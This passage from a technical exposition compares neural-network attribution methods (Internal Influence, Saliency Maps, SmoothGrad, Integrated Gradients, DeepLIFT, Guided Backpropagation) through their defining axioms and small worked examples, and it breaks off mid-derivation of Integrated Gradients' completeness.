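Leino and colleagues took the idea behind distributional marginality from H. P. Young's work on dividing jointly earned money fairly. Young's chapter *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) states the marginality principle, which is that a participant's share should depend only on that participant's own contribution to output. A cooperative game lists how much each coalition, or group of players, can earn. Suppose Ann earns 10 alone, Bob earns 20 alone, and together they earn 50. Ann's marginal contributions are 10 alone and 30 when she joins Bob. If Bob became able to earn 100 alone and the pair 130, Ann's marginal contributions would still be 10 and 30, so her share should not change.

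The Shapley value averages each player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join. It gives Ann (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and Bob (20 + 40)/2 = 30, which add up to the 50 they have to share. Paying each person what they add to the full team would take 70, because Ann adds 30 to Bob's earnings and Bob adds 40 to Ann's.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is symmetric, efficient and strongly monotonic. Symmetry means that interchangeable players receive equal shares, and efficiency means that the shares add up to the total. Strong monotonicity means that a player's share must not fall if the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young remarked that the proof uses only a consequence of strong monotonicity, called marginality, which is that a player's share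 depends only on that player's marginal contributions. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) states the theorem with each condition and quotes Young's description of marginality as "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition".

In his proof, Young replaces a complicated game with a simpler one in which a given player has the same marginal contributions, and concludes that the player's share is the same in both. In the 2018 proof, Leino and colleagues similarly replace a network with a linear function that has the same slope. The results differ because Young then uses efficiency to fix the shares in the simpler game, while Leino and colleagues use linear agreement to fix the influences in the linear function. Their influences therefore don't have to add up to any total, but Integrated Gradients attributions do because of the completeness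 axiom.

For smooth functions, the partial derivative replaces the marginal contribution. Young's original principle then requires input i to have equal influence on two functions if their partial derivatives for i agree everywhere. Distributional marginality requires this whenever the derivatives agree on P. This version covers more pairs of functions, so it is logically stronger than the original. Leino and colleagues call it weaker, though they correctly write that it implies the original. Two functions with the same slope for x_i everywhere change by the same amount over a unit step, so the unit-step measure satisfies Young's principle. Of the theorem's axioms, it fails only distributional marginality, so the theorem would be false if Young's principle replaced that axiom.

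Economists had already derived averaged derivatives from axioms. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, used a monotonicity axiom to single out a pricing rule named after Aumann and Shapley, without assuming that prices add up when costs do. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, studied a producer who makes several goods at a joint cost F and has to set a price for each. Their four axioms require that

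- prices don't depend on units of measurement,
- goods with the same effect on cost have the same price,
- prices add up when the cost splits into parts such as labour and materials,
- prices are never negative if producing more never lowers the cost.

Every rule that meets these axioms has the form

$$\text{price of good } i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(ta)\,d\mu(t)$$

where a is the list of quantities produced and μ assigns weights to points on the straight line from zero to a. The axioms force the average onto that line but leave the weights open. Putting a total weight of 1 at the end of the line gives marginal cost, the slope at a itself, and spreading the weight evenly gives the Aumann–Shapley price. Samet and Tauman also show that a stricter version of the last axiom, which considers only costs near a, leaves just a constant multiple of marginal cost. To fix the constant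 at one, they require a price of 1 when the cost function is F(x) = x, which is linear agreement for a single input. In the 2018 theorem, the user supplies the distribution, which can lie anywhere, and the axioms settle everything else.

### Without distribution linearity

The median derivative meets both remaining axioms but breaks distribution linearity. In a linear model the slope is the same at every input, so the median is the coefficient, and if two functions have the same slopes on P, their medians are equal. But if three inputs have slopes of 0, 0 and 9, distribution linearity requires an equal mixture of the three point masses to have an influence of 3, and the median is 0. The largest slope, or an average that leaves out the extreme slopes, would also break distribution linearity.

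A user who worries about outliers might well prefer the median. If 99 photographs have a slope of 0.1 and one has a slope of 50, the mean is about 0.6, six times the typical slope. The median stays at 0.1. However, medians of groups don't combine into the median of the whole, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two groups of three photographs have the following slopes for hidden units A and B:

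| Unit | Slopes in group 1 | Median | Slopes in group 2 | Median | Median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9, 1, 2 | 1 | −9, 3, 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 9 | 0 | 2, 2, 9 | 2 | 2 |

By the median, A is more influential than B in both groups but less influential overall. Distribution linearity makes this impossible, because the overall influence is always the same weighted average of the influences in the groups. The axiom is useful for breaking a result down by type of input, and anyone can still look for outliers in the table of slopes.

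*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) adopts a similar axiom for measuring how much a concept such as stripes contributes to the prediction "zebra". The axiom requires that the concept's impact on each example depend only on that example, and that the total impact be the sum over all examples. The paper points out that standard measures of a classifier's error make the same assumption when they add up the loss on each example.

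Distribution linearity excludes measures that compare examples with one another. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) derives a family of such measures from six axioms, one of which requires that features have no influence on average when the labels are random. These measures use labelled data points instead of gradients, so a dataset with a single point gives every feature an influence of zero. A larger dataset is a mixture of single points, so distribution linearity would make all its influences zero too.

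Variance is another example. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) argues from axioms that the influence of a component of a linear regression is its variance. An input that never varies then has no influence, however large its coefficient, so variance also violates linear agreement. If the component is always 0 in one group and always 1 in another group of equal size, its variance is zero within each group but a quarter overall. Distribution linearity rules out this between-group part, which is needed to explain why predictions differ across a population.

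### From inputs to hidden units

The two remaining axioms tie the influence of hidden units to that of inputs. Several slices can expose the same hidden unit. In the two-unit network, we cut after z₁ and z₂, but another slice could expose x₁ and z₂ and leave the computation of z₁ = ReLU(x₁) to the later part of the network. Since z₂ is the same in both slices, its influence should be the same too.

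Leino and colleagues make this precise by defining j-equivalent slices. Write h(x)₋ⱼzⱼ for the list of hidden values h(x) with the value of unit j replaced by zⱼ. Slices (g₁, h₁) and (g₂, h₂) are j-equivalent if, for every input x and every replacement value zⱼ,

$$h_1(x)_j=h_2(x)_j\quad\text{and}\quad g_1\big(h_1(x)_{-j}z_j\big)=g_2\big(h_2(x)_{-j}z_j\big)$$

Two slices are j-equivalent if unit j has the same value in both and overwriting that value has the same effect on the output. Slice invariance requires j-equivalent slices to give unit j the same influence. It does not require influence to stay the same when a unit is rescaled. Multiplying a unit's value by ten makes it a different function of the input, so the slices before and after the change are not j-equivalent.

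The preprocessing axiom concerns an input that the other inputs determine completely. Let f₁(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5x₂, and suppose x₂ is always twice x₁ in the data. One could build a network f₂ that receives only x₁, computes 2x₁ in a hidden unit, and passes both values to f₁. The axiom requires this hidden unit to have the same influence in f₂ as x₂ has in f₁, which is 5. In general, if P(X_i = h_i(X₋ᵢ)) = 1, where X₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except i, then a hidden unit that computes h_i must have the same influence as the input it replaces.

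One could object that a user can set an input freely, but a hidden unit changes only when the inputs change. The preprocessing axiom and Internal Influence both ignore this difference, which is why the switched-off unit b in the background section kept its slope of 5. Anyone who wants a unit's score to reflect how easily the inputs can move it should reject the axiom.

The proof for hidden units uses the lemma from the previous section, which lets us treat a hidden layer as an input layer. Leino and colleagues prove the lemma by writing the average over the distribution of hidden values as a double integral over hidden values and inputs, then swapping the order of integration. For each input x, only the hidden values z = h(x) contribute, so the result is the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ at h(x) over P. For example, if 5 photographs in a dataset of 10 produce the same hidden values, the slope at those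 values has a total weight of one half, whether we average over photographs (five terms weighted one tenth each) or over hidden values (one term weighted one half).

The second theorem is that Internal Influence is the only measure satisfying slice invariance and preprocessing. It satisfies slice invariance because the functions g₁ and g₂ of two j-equivalent slices agree for every value of zⱼ, so their slopes agree too. It satisfies preprocessing because if x_i always equals h_i(x₋ᵢ), replacing one with the other doesn't change the points at which we measure the slope.

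For uniqueness, take any slice (g, h) and any unit j. Build a new slice that exposes the original inputs x together with the single hidden value zⱼ, and let

$$g'(x,z_j)=g\big(h(x)_{-j}z_j\big)$$

compute all other hidden values from x. The new slice is j-equivalent to the old one. If we now regard g′ as a network with zⱼ as an extra input, the other inputs determine that extra input exactly, since zⱼ = hⱼ(x). By preprocessing, the hidden unit has the influence of this extra input, and by slice invariance it has the same influence in the original slice. It remains to show that the influence of the extra input is the average derivative of g′ with respect to zⱼ.

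The theorem as printed omits three axioms that it needs, namely linear agreement, distributional marginality and distribution linearity. Leino and colleagues cite the lemma for this last step, but the lemma relates two averages of derivatives and can't show that influence is an average of derivatives. The theorem for inputs shows that, and it requires all three axioms. Slice invariance and preprocessing alone are not enough, because the mean absolute derivative of g with respect to zⱼ satisfies both, as does a rule that gives every input and hidden unit an influence of zero.

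The second theorem can be repaired by including all five axioms in its statement. Given any measure for inputs, the last two axioms allow only one way to extend it to hidden units. The choice between the mean derivative and its rivals therefore depends only on the three axioms for inputs.

### Points without a derivative

The theorems assume that f is differentiable, but networks built from ReLUs, including VGG16, have kinks where the slope jumps. If P is a point mass on a kink, there is no slope to compare under distributional marginality, so the axioms leave the influence undefined. This can happen in practice. If a network has no bias terms, a completely black image puts every first-layer unit exactly on its kink.

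The usual convention of a zero slope at the kink still gives a number, but it can break linear agreement. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x for every input, so the influence should be 1, but at zero backpropagation adds two slopes of zero and returns 0. Using a slope of one half at the kink gives 1 for this network, but it can assign different influences to networks that compute the same function. ReLU(x) and ReLU(ReLU(x)) are equal for every input, yet at zero backpropagation returns a half for ReLU(x) and a quarter for ReLU(ReLU(x)).

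If P spreads its probability smoothly over the inputs, kinks don't affect input influence. A ReLU network is linear within each of finitely many regions of the input space, and the boundaries between regions have probability zero under P. Kinks can occur only at these boundaries, though not every boundary has one. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, has no kink at zero. Within a region with slope s, linear agreement and distributional marginality give an influence of s, and distribution linearity then weights each region's influence by its probability.

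The influence of a hidden unit can be undefined even when P is smooth, because a ReLU maps many different inputs to exactly zero. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, z = ReLU(x), and the output is ReLU(z). The influence of x is one half, since the slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. But the influence of z is undefined, because z is zero for half of all inputs and ReLU(z) has a kink there.

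Haimanko (2001) solved a related problem for prices in *Cost sharing*. Costs often have kinks, such as when a producer switches to a cheaper combination of materials. Haimanko steps off each kink by an infinitely small amount in a random direction, measures the slope there and averages over the directions. For ReLU at zero, half the directions give a slope of 0 and half give 1, so the average is one half. Because the result depends only on the function and not on how it is written, ReLU(ReLU(x)) also gets one half, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, gets 1. For a function that returns the larger of two inputs, each input gets one half by symmetry when they are equal.

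The directions come from a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. Weighted sums of independent Cauchy variables are also Cauchy, so merging several equivalent goods into one doesn't change their price. Haimanko proves that this pricing rule is the only one that meets five standard axioms for piecewise linear costs. The proof applies only to costs that never fall as production rises, which excludes most networks. One of the axioms also requires prices to cover the total cost, which Leino and colleagues do not require of influence.

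## Saliency Maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad as three choices of distribution

Saliency Maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all score a network's inputs, so they share the simplest slice, in which h is the identity. They differ mainly in the distribution of interest. For each input x, a method uses its own distribution P_x, and the averaged gradient becomes

$$\chi_i(f,P_x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P_x}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(u)\right]$$

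### Three distributions

For a Saliency Map, Simonyan and colleagues compute

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where S_c is the logit of class c and I₀ is the image. This is the averaged gradient with f = S_c and a point mass at the image as P_x.

SmoothGrad started from an observation about that gradient. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image so slightly that people could not see the difference, yet the derivative for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They wanted to average each derivative over nearby images, with weights from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. An exact average is out of reach with so many pixels, so they estimated it from n noisy copies:

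$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

As n grows, this approaches χ_i(f, P_x), where P_x is a Gaussian centred on x with standard deviation σ in every direction.

Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients, for a baseline x′, as

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

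If α is uniform between 0 and 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) is uniformly distributed on the line segment from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral in Integrated Gradients is therefore the average gradient over that segment, which is the internal influence under this distribution. Integrated Gradients multiplies the influence of feature i by (x_i − x′_i).

Leino and colleagues name the point mass and the line as special cases, but call the second only "similar to" Integrated Gradients. They don't mention SmoothGrad. Lu and colleagues appear to have been the first to state the Gaussian case explicitly, in November 2020. Their remark on the line needs two corrections. It omits the factor (x − x′), and the printed path, x + α(x − x_b) with baseline x_b, starts at the input and leads away from the baseline.

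### Where the published methods depart from the average

The factor (x_i − x′_i) turns influence into attribution. It also gives zero attribution to every input that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero even if the class score is highly sensitive to it.

Published heatmaps often discard signs as well. A Saliency Map keeps only the largest absolute slope among a pixel's colour channels, so a pixel with slopes of −5, 1 and 2 gets the same score, 5, as a pixel with slopes of 5, 1 and 2. This breaks linear agreement, because a negative coefficient comes out positive. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) includes the absolute value in its definition of the gradient map.

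Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this is because the sign depends on the surroundings. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a light background may lower it. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, the sign is informative.

It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of a picture, then averaged the maps. Each map already contained absolute values, so the result can differ from the influence over the distribution of those ten versions, which averages the signed slopes. If a pixel has a slope of 4 in one version and −4 in another, averaging the two maps gives 4, whereas the influence is zero.

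The quantity of interest can also differ. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a logit, while Sundararajan and colleagues use the softmax score in their image experiments. Two maps of the same photograph may therefore differ even if they use the same distribution.

### Three small functions

Three functions are simple enough to compute every version by hand. The baseline is zero throughout.

| Function and input | Gradient | Average gradient on the line | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
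|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.159 for σ = 1; 0.023 for σ = 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (1.5, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | undefined | undefined | undefined | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first function is the saturating score from the background section, whose gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise of the score. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. The slope is 1 at copies that fall below 1 and 0 at the rest, so the average is the probability that a copy falls below 1. This is Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. It is close to zero when σ is small, because the noise then rarely reaches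 the region where the slope is 1.

In the second function, the slope for x₁ is the value of x₂, and vice versa. Along the line, x₂ averages 1.5 and x₁ averages 1, so Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 × 2 = 3 for x₁ and 1 × 3 = 3 for x₂, splitting the product of 6 equally. The noise in SmoothGrad has a mean of zero, so the average slopes are the same as at the input itself, where a small increase in x₁ has a larger effect than the same increase in x₂. This is consistent with the equal split because the slopes measure influence, while Integrated Gradients gives attributions.

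The third function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns attributions, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. If it uses x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with a slope of zero at the kink, both the gradient and Integrated Gradients are (0, 1). If it uses x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), they are (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, which doesn't exclude this case because a line has no volume in that space.

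Random noise almost never leaves the two inputs exactly equal. In half of the noisy copies x₁ is larger, and in the other half x₂ is. The larger input has a slope of 1, so SmoothGrad gives each input one half for any σ, as Haimanko's pricing rule does.

The three methods agree on linear models once we scale them alike. If f(x) = Σα_k x_k + b, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return α_i. Integrated Gradients returns α_i(x_i − x′_i), and multiplying the other two by x_i − x′_i gives the same result. This scaling can reverse a ranking. The earlier house-price model has coefficients of 3 for floor area and 20 for bathrooms. For a house with an area of 100 and two bathrooms, and a baseline of zero, bathrooms rank first by influence, 20 to 3, while floor area ranks first by attribution, 300 to 40.

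### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of another function, the average output over noisy inputs:

$$\tilde f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \nabla\tilde f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The second equation holds because moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the average output changes at the average of the individual rates. Averaging smooths out small fluctuations in f, even though each copy is a noisier image than x.

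*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the result using a lemma for locally Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change is bounded on every bounded region and which therefore have no jumps. A classifier that returns 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has zero slope on both sides, so its averaged gradient is zero, even though its blurred version rises smoothly through the threshold. ReLU networks with logit or softmax outputs have no jumps.

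The same lemma gives a second formula for SmoothGrad:

$$\nabla\tilde f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

This formula needs only the outputs for noisy inputs, so in principle one could estimate SmoothGrad for a network without access to its gradients.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, adds that signed SmoothGrad satisfies the same axioms as the gradient, but for the blurred model. How much this tells us about the original model depends on how closely the blurred model matches it. With σ = 1, blurring lowers the saturating score at x = 2 from 1 to 0.917. It raises the maximum at (1, 1) from 1 to about 1.56, because the larger of two noisy numbers tends to exceed their common mean. Blurring does not change x₁x₂.

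Taking absolute values or squares of SmoothGrad's entries generally produces something that is not the gradient of any function. In the gradient of a smooth function of two inputs, the first entry must change with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁. For x₁x₂, SmoothGrad is (x₂, x₁), and both rates are 1. With absolute values it becomes (|x₂|, |x₁|), and at (2, −3) the rates are −1 and 1. With squares, they are −6 and 4. Taking the absolute value of each noisy gradient before averaging doesn't produce a gradient either, because the rates still have opposite signs.

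"Squared SmoothGrad" can refer to two procedures that are easy to confuse. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* averages the noisy gradients and then squares the result, while the other procedure squares each noisy gradient before averaging. For f(x) = |x| at zero, the noisy slopes are 1 and −1 with equal probability, so the first procedure gives 0 and the second gives 1. The second result always exceeds the first by the variance of the slopes, which Adebayo and colleagues treat as a separate method called VarGrad.

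*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) uses Taylor's theorem to relate SmoothGrad and VarGrad to the plain gradient. Near x, each noisy gradient equals the gradient at x plus terms in higher derivatives. The gradient at x is the same for every noisy sample, so it drops out of the variance, which is what VarGrad computes. VarGrad therefore measures how much the gradient varies around x, and it is zero for every linear model, however large the coefficients.

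However, a Taylor series approximates SmoothGrad poorly for ReLU networks. Within each linear region, all second and higher derivatives are zero, so the series at x predicts that SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient. For the saturating score at x = 2, it predicts 0, but the actual value is 0.159 because some noisy copies of the input fall on the other side of the kink. The derivatives at x contain no information about the kink.

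### Samples, steps and cost

A Saliency Map needs one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* uses 50 copies and 15% noise.

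A SmoothGrad map can look stable before its values are accurate. The error of a sample mean shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. For the saturating score with σ = 1, each noisy slope is either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.37/√50, or about 0.05, a third of the true value of 0.159. With σ = 0.5, only about one copy in 44 has a slope of 1, so there is a 32% chance that none of the 50 does and SmoothGrad returns exactly zero.

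For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Big)$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. It reports using 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was more strongly non-linear. On the saturating score, 20 steps give 0.9, 50 give 0.96 and 300 give 0.993. The sum is low because it takes the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. Taking it at the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with 50 steps.

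Users can check this approximation by adding up the attributions, which should total f(x) − f(x′). If they don't, Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more steps. The check can miss errors that cancel between inputs. SmoothGrad has no such total, but users can repeat the calculation with fresh noise and see how much the result changes.

With a single step, the only point in the sum is the input itself, so Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline becomes gradient times input, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. This approximation can be bad: for x₁x₂ at (2, 3), for example, it gives attributions of (6, 6), which add up to twice the product.

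### Other distributions on and around the line

The weights along the line don't have to be equal. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws the baseline at random from points between x′ and x, computes Integrated Gradients from each and averages the results. The gradient at a point on the line then counts for all random baselines that lie before that point. If G(t) is the probability that the baseline lies within the first fraction t of the line, the result is

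$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 G(t)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

When the random baselines are spread evenly, G(t) = t, so points near the input get more weight. The weights integrate to one half, so the method equals the average gradient along the line, taken with density 2t, times (x_i − x′_i)/2.

For the saturating score it gives 0.25 instead of 1. The total is now the output at the input minus the average output along the line (1 − 0.75), rather than the rise from the fixed baseline x′.

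Gradient SHAP combines the noise used in SmoothGrad with the straight line used in Integrated Gradients. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms*, the method adds Gaussian noise to the input, picks a random point between a baseline and the noisy input, and takes the gradient there. The final values are the average of the gradient times the difference between input and baseline.

With several baselines, this difference varies from draw to draw, so we can't compute the influence first and then multiply it by a single factor. Suppose we explain the saturating score at 2 without noise, using baselines of 0 and 1 equally often. Integrated Gradients gives 1 from the first baseline and 0 from the second, an average of 0.5. But the influence, which is the average slope, is 0.25 and the average difference is 1.5, so multiplying them gives only 0.375.

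### One class in TruLens

*Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library that four of the five inventors of Internal Influence helped to build. The library's central class, InternalInfluence, takes the slice, the quantity of interest and the distribution of interest as arguments. Another argument, multiply_activation, sets whether to multiply by the activation.

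In TruLens, InputAttribution is essentially an alias for InternalInfluence with the slice set at the input, and IntegratedGradients is an alias that also sets the distribution to a line with 50 points. SmoothGrad is not listed as a separate class, but users can obtain it by passing a Gaussian distribution to InternalInfluence.

Because the multiplication is on by default and InputAttribution's default distribution is a point, a user who expects a Saliency Map gets gradient times input. The settings have the following effects for x₁x₂ at (2, 3), apart from sampling error:

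| Distribution | With multiplication (default) | Without multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Point at the input | (6, 6): gradient times input | (3, 2): plain gradient |
| Gaussian around the input | (6, 6): SmoothGrad times input | (3, 2): SmoothGrad |
| Line from a zero baseline | (3, 3): Integrated Gradients | (1.5, 1): average gradient on the line |

For the line, TruLens subtracts the baseline from the multiplier, which becomes x − x′ instead of x. The Gaussian class takes the variance of the noise, so σ = 0.5 must be entered as 0.25.

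The library also has separate settings for the layer where it draws samples and the layer it explains. To measure a hidden layer with Integrated Gradients' distribution, the user keeps the line at the input and changes only the layer to explain. Text needs another separation because no word lies halfway between "hello" and a blank marker. The user chooses the baseline among words, and the library draws the line between the vectors that represent them.

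TruLens' user guide *Attribution Parameterization* oversimplifies in saying that Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Shapley values differ from Saliency Maps only in their sampling strategies. Integrated Gradients also needs a factor, the input minus the baseline. Shapley values need a different distribution for each input feature, because they change one feature at a time while the others stay at their baseline or actual values. Grad-CAM adds no noise, although the guide describes it as an average over Gaussian inputs. The library's technical reference correctly associates the Gaussian with SmoothGrad.

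### Other unifying frameworks

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat attribution methods as ways of approximating a network by a simpler function in some neighbourhood. This gives another route to the averaged gradient. Suppose we want a linear function whose slopes w match the network's slopes as closely as possible over P, measured by the squared error

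$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}\,\|\nabla f(u)-w\|^2$$

The best w is the mean of ∇f(u), which is the influence. For Gaussian noise, a least-squares fit of the linear function to the outputs gives the same w, by the second formula for SmoothGrad above.

Their framework also covers Integrated Gradients, including its factor of x_i. If we multiply each input by a scale that runs from 0 to 1 and differentiate with respect to the scale, the chain rule gives x_i times the usual slope. This generality requires choosing an error measure as well as a neighbourhood, and they also prove that no method is best in every neighbourhood.

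Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed SmoothTaylor in 2020 as a bridge between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. It averages (x_i − z_i) ∂f/∂x_i(z) over noisy copies z of the input x. The factor (x_i − z_i) changes sign from copy to copy, unlike the corresponding factor in Integrated Gradients. If the noise is symmetric around x, the terms cancel in a linear model, so the signed average is zero for every input. SmoothTaylor therefore can't match the other three methods on linear models, even after rescaling.

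*Local Additive Feature Attribution* classifies methods by their formulas and the axioms they satisfy, rather than deriving them all from one average. It describes gradient times input as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the origin, which isn't quite right, because the gradient is taken at x and the expansion is therefore around x. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the first-order term around the origin is zero, whereas gradient times input sums to 12.

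Some methods add noise to the network's weights. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses SmoothGrad together with NoiseGrad, which perturbs the weights, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both weights and inputs. Internal Influence, as defined, keeps the weights fixed, so it does not cover NoiseGrad or FusionGrad. One could extend it to cover them by treating the weights as additional inputs and averaging over both, but the result would describe a collection of similar networks instead of the one in use.

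### Methods that no distribution can reproduce

Some popular methods also send a signal backwards through the network, but they modify the rules used to compute gradients. Averaging the gradient over a distribution cannot reproduce these methods, whichever distribution is chosen, because their results depend on how the network computes its function, not just on the function itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that show this:

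$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks have the same output for every input. When x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside their outer ReLUs are equal, and when x₁ is less than 1, both outputs are zero. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

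DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline and passes back ratios of these changes instead of slopes. In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half. The inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the change in the sum, so their attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In g, the sum and the output both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The first inner ReLU rises by only 2, and the attributions are (2, −1). Both pairs add up to the output of 1, but the threshold of 1 affects both attributions in f and reduces only that of x₁ in g.

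Sundararajan and colleagues say the discrepancy arises because the chain rule does not hold for finite changes. Their formula is misleading, because the intermediate change cancels along a single chain of numbers and the rule holds. The problem arises when several inputs feed into one unit.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, according to how much each unit contributed to the layer above. It also gives different results for f and g.

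Guided Backpropagation changes the rule for passing a signal backward through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through if the ReLU's input is positive. An earlier method, DeconvNet, lets it through if the signal itself is positive, and Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is its only difference from the gradient. Guided Backpropagation requires both conditions. In the network f at (3, 1), the signal arriving at ReLU(x₂) is −1, so Guided Backpropagation blocks it and gives x₂ a score of zero, even though a small increase in x₂ lowers the output by the same amount. The method gives x₂ a score of zero at every other input too, although the output depends on x₂.

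In their comparison of methods, Leino and colleagues say that Guided Backpropagation satisfies Young's marginality principle, but a small example contradicts this. The networks −ReLU(x) and −x − ReLU(−x) compute the same function, so their derivatives are equal wherever they exist, and both are −1 at x = 1. At that point, Guided Backpropagation returns 0 for the first network because the signal entering its ReLU is negative. It returns −1 for the second because the signal reaches x directly through the term −x.

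## The axioms of Integrated Gradients and the dispute over completeness

Internal Influence is based on axioms about slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues chose different axioms because they wanted to divide the change in a network's output, from a baseline to an input, among the input's features. They led to Integrated Gradients, and researchers still check new methods against these axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, checks a variant that follows causal paths against each axiom and explains why the variant fails one.

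### The six axioms

Write A_i(f) for the attribution that a method gives to feature i of the input x, for a function f and a baseline x′. The axioms are:

- **Sensitivity(a):** if x and x′ differ in only one feature and f(x) ≠ f(x′), that feature has a non-zero attribution.
- **Sensitivity(b)**, also known as dummy: if f does not depend on feature i, then A_i(f) = 0.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function have the same attributions.
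- **Linearity:** A_i(af + bg) = aA_i(f) + bA_i(g) for any numbers a and b.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Symmetry preservation:** if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal.

Sensitivity(a) guards against saturation. Training can end at different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance so that attributions don't depend on which of these weights training reaches.

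*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows in a lemma that linearity and sensitivity(b) together imply Young's marginality principle. If f and g have the same slope for feature i everywhere, then f − g does not depend on that feature. Its attribution in f − g is zero by sensitivity(b), so A_i(f) = A_i(g) by linearity. Attribution and influence therefore both depend only on a feature's own slopes.

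The two lists of axioms give different results for linear functions. For f(x) = Σα_k x_k, linear agreement sets the influence of feature i to α_i, while completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) together set its attribution to α_i(x_i − x′_i). Linearity allows each term to be attributed separately. For the term α_i x_i, sensitivity(b) gives every other feature zero, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change.

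### Why the attributions add up

The completeness of Integrated Gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a rate of change is the total change. Let φ(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output as we move along the line from the baseline (t = 0) to the input (t = 1). The chain rule gives

$$\varphi'(t)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)$$

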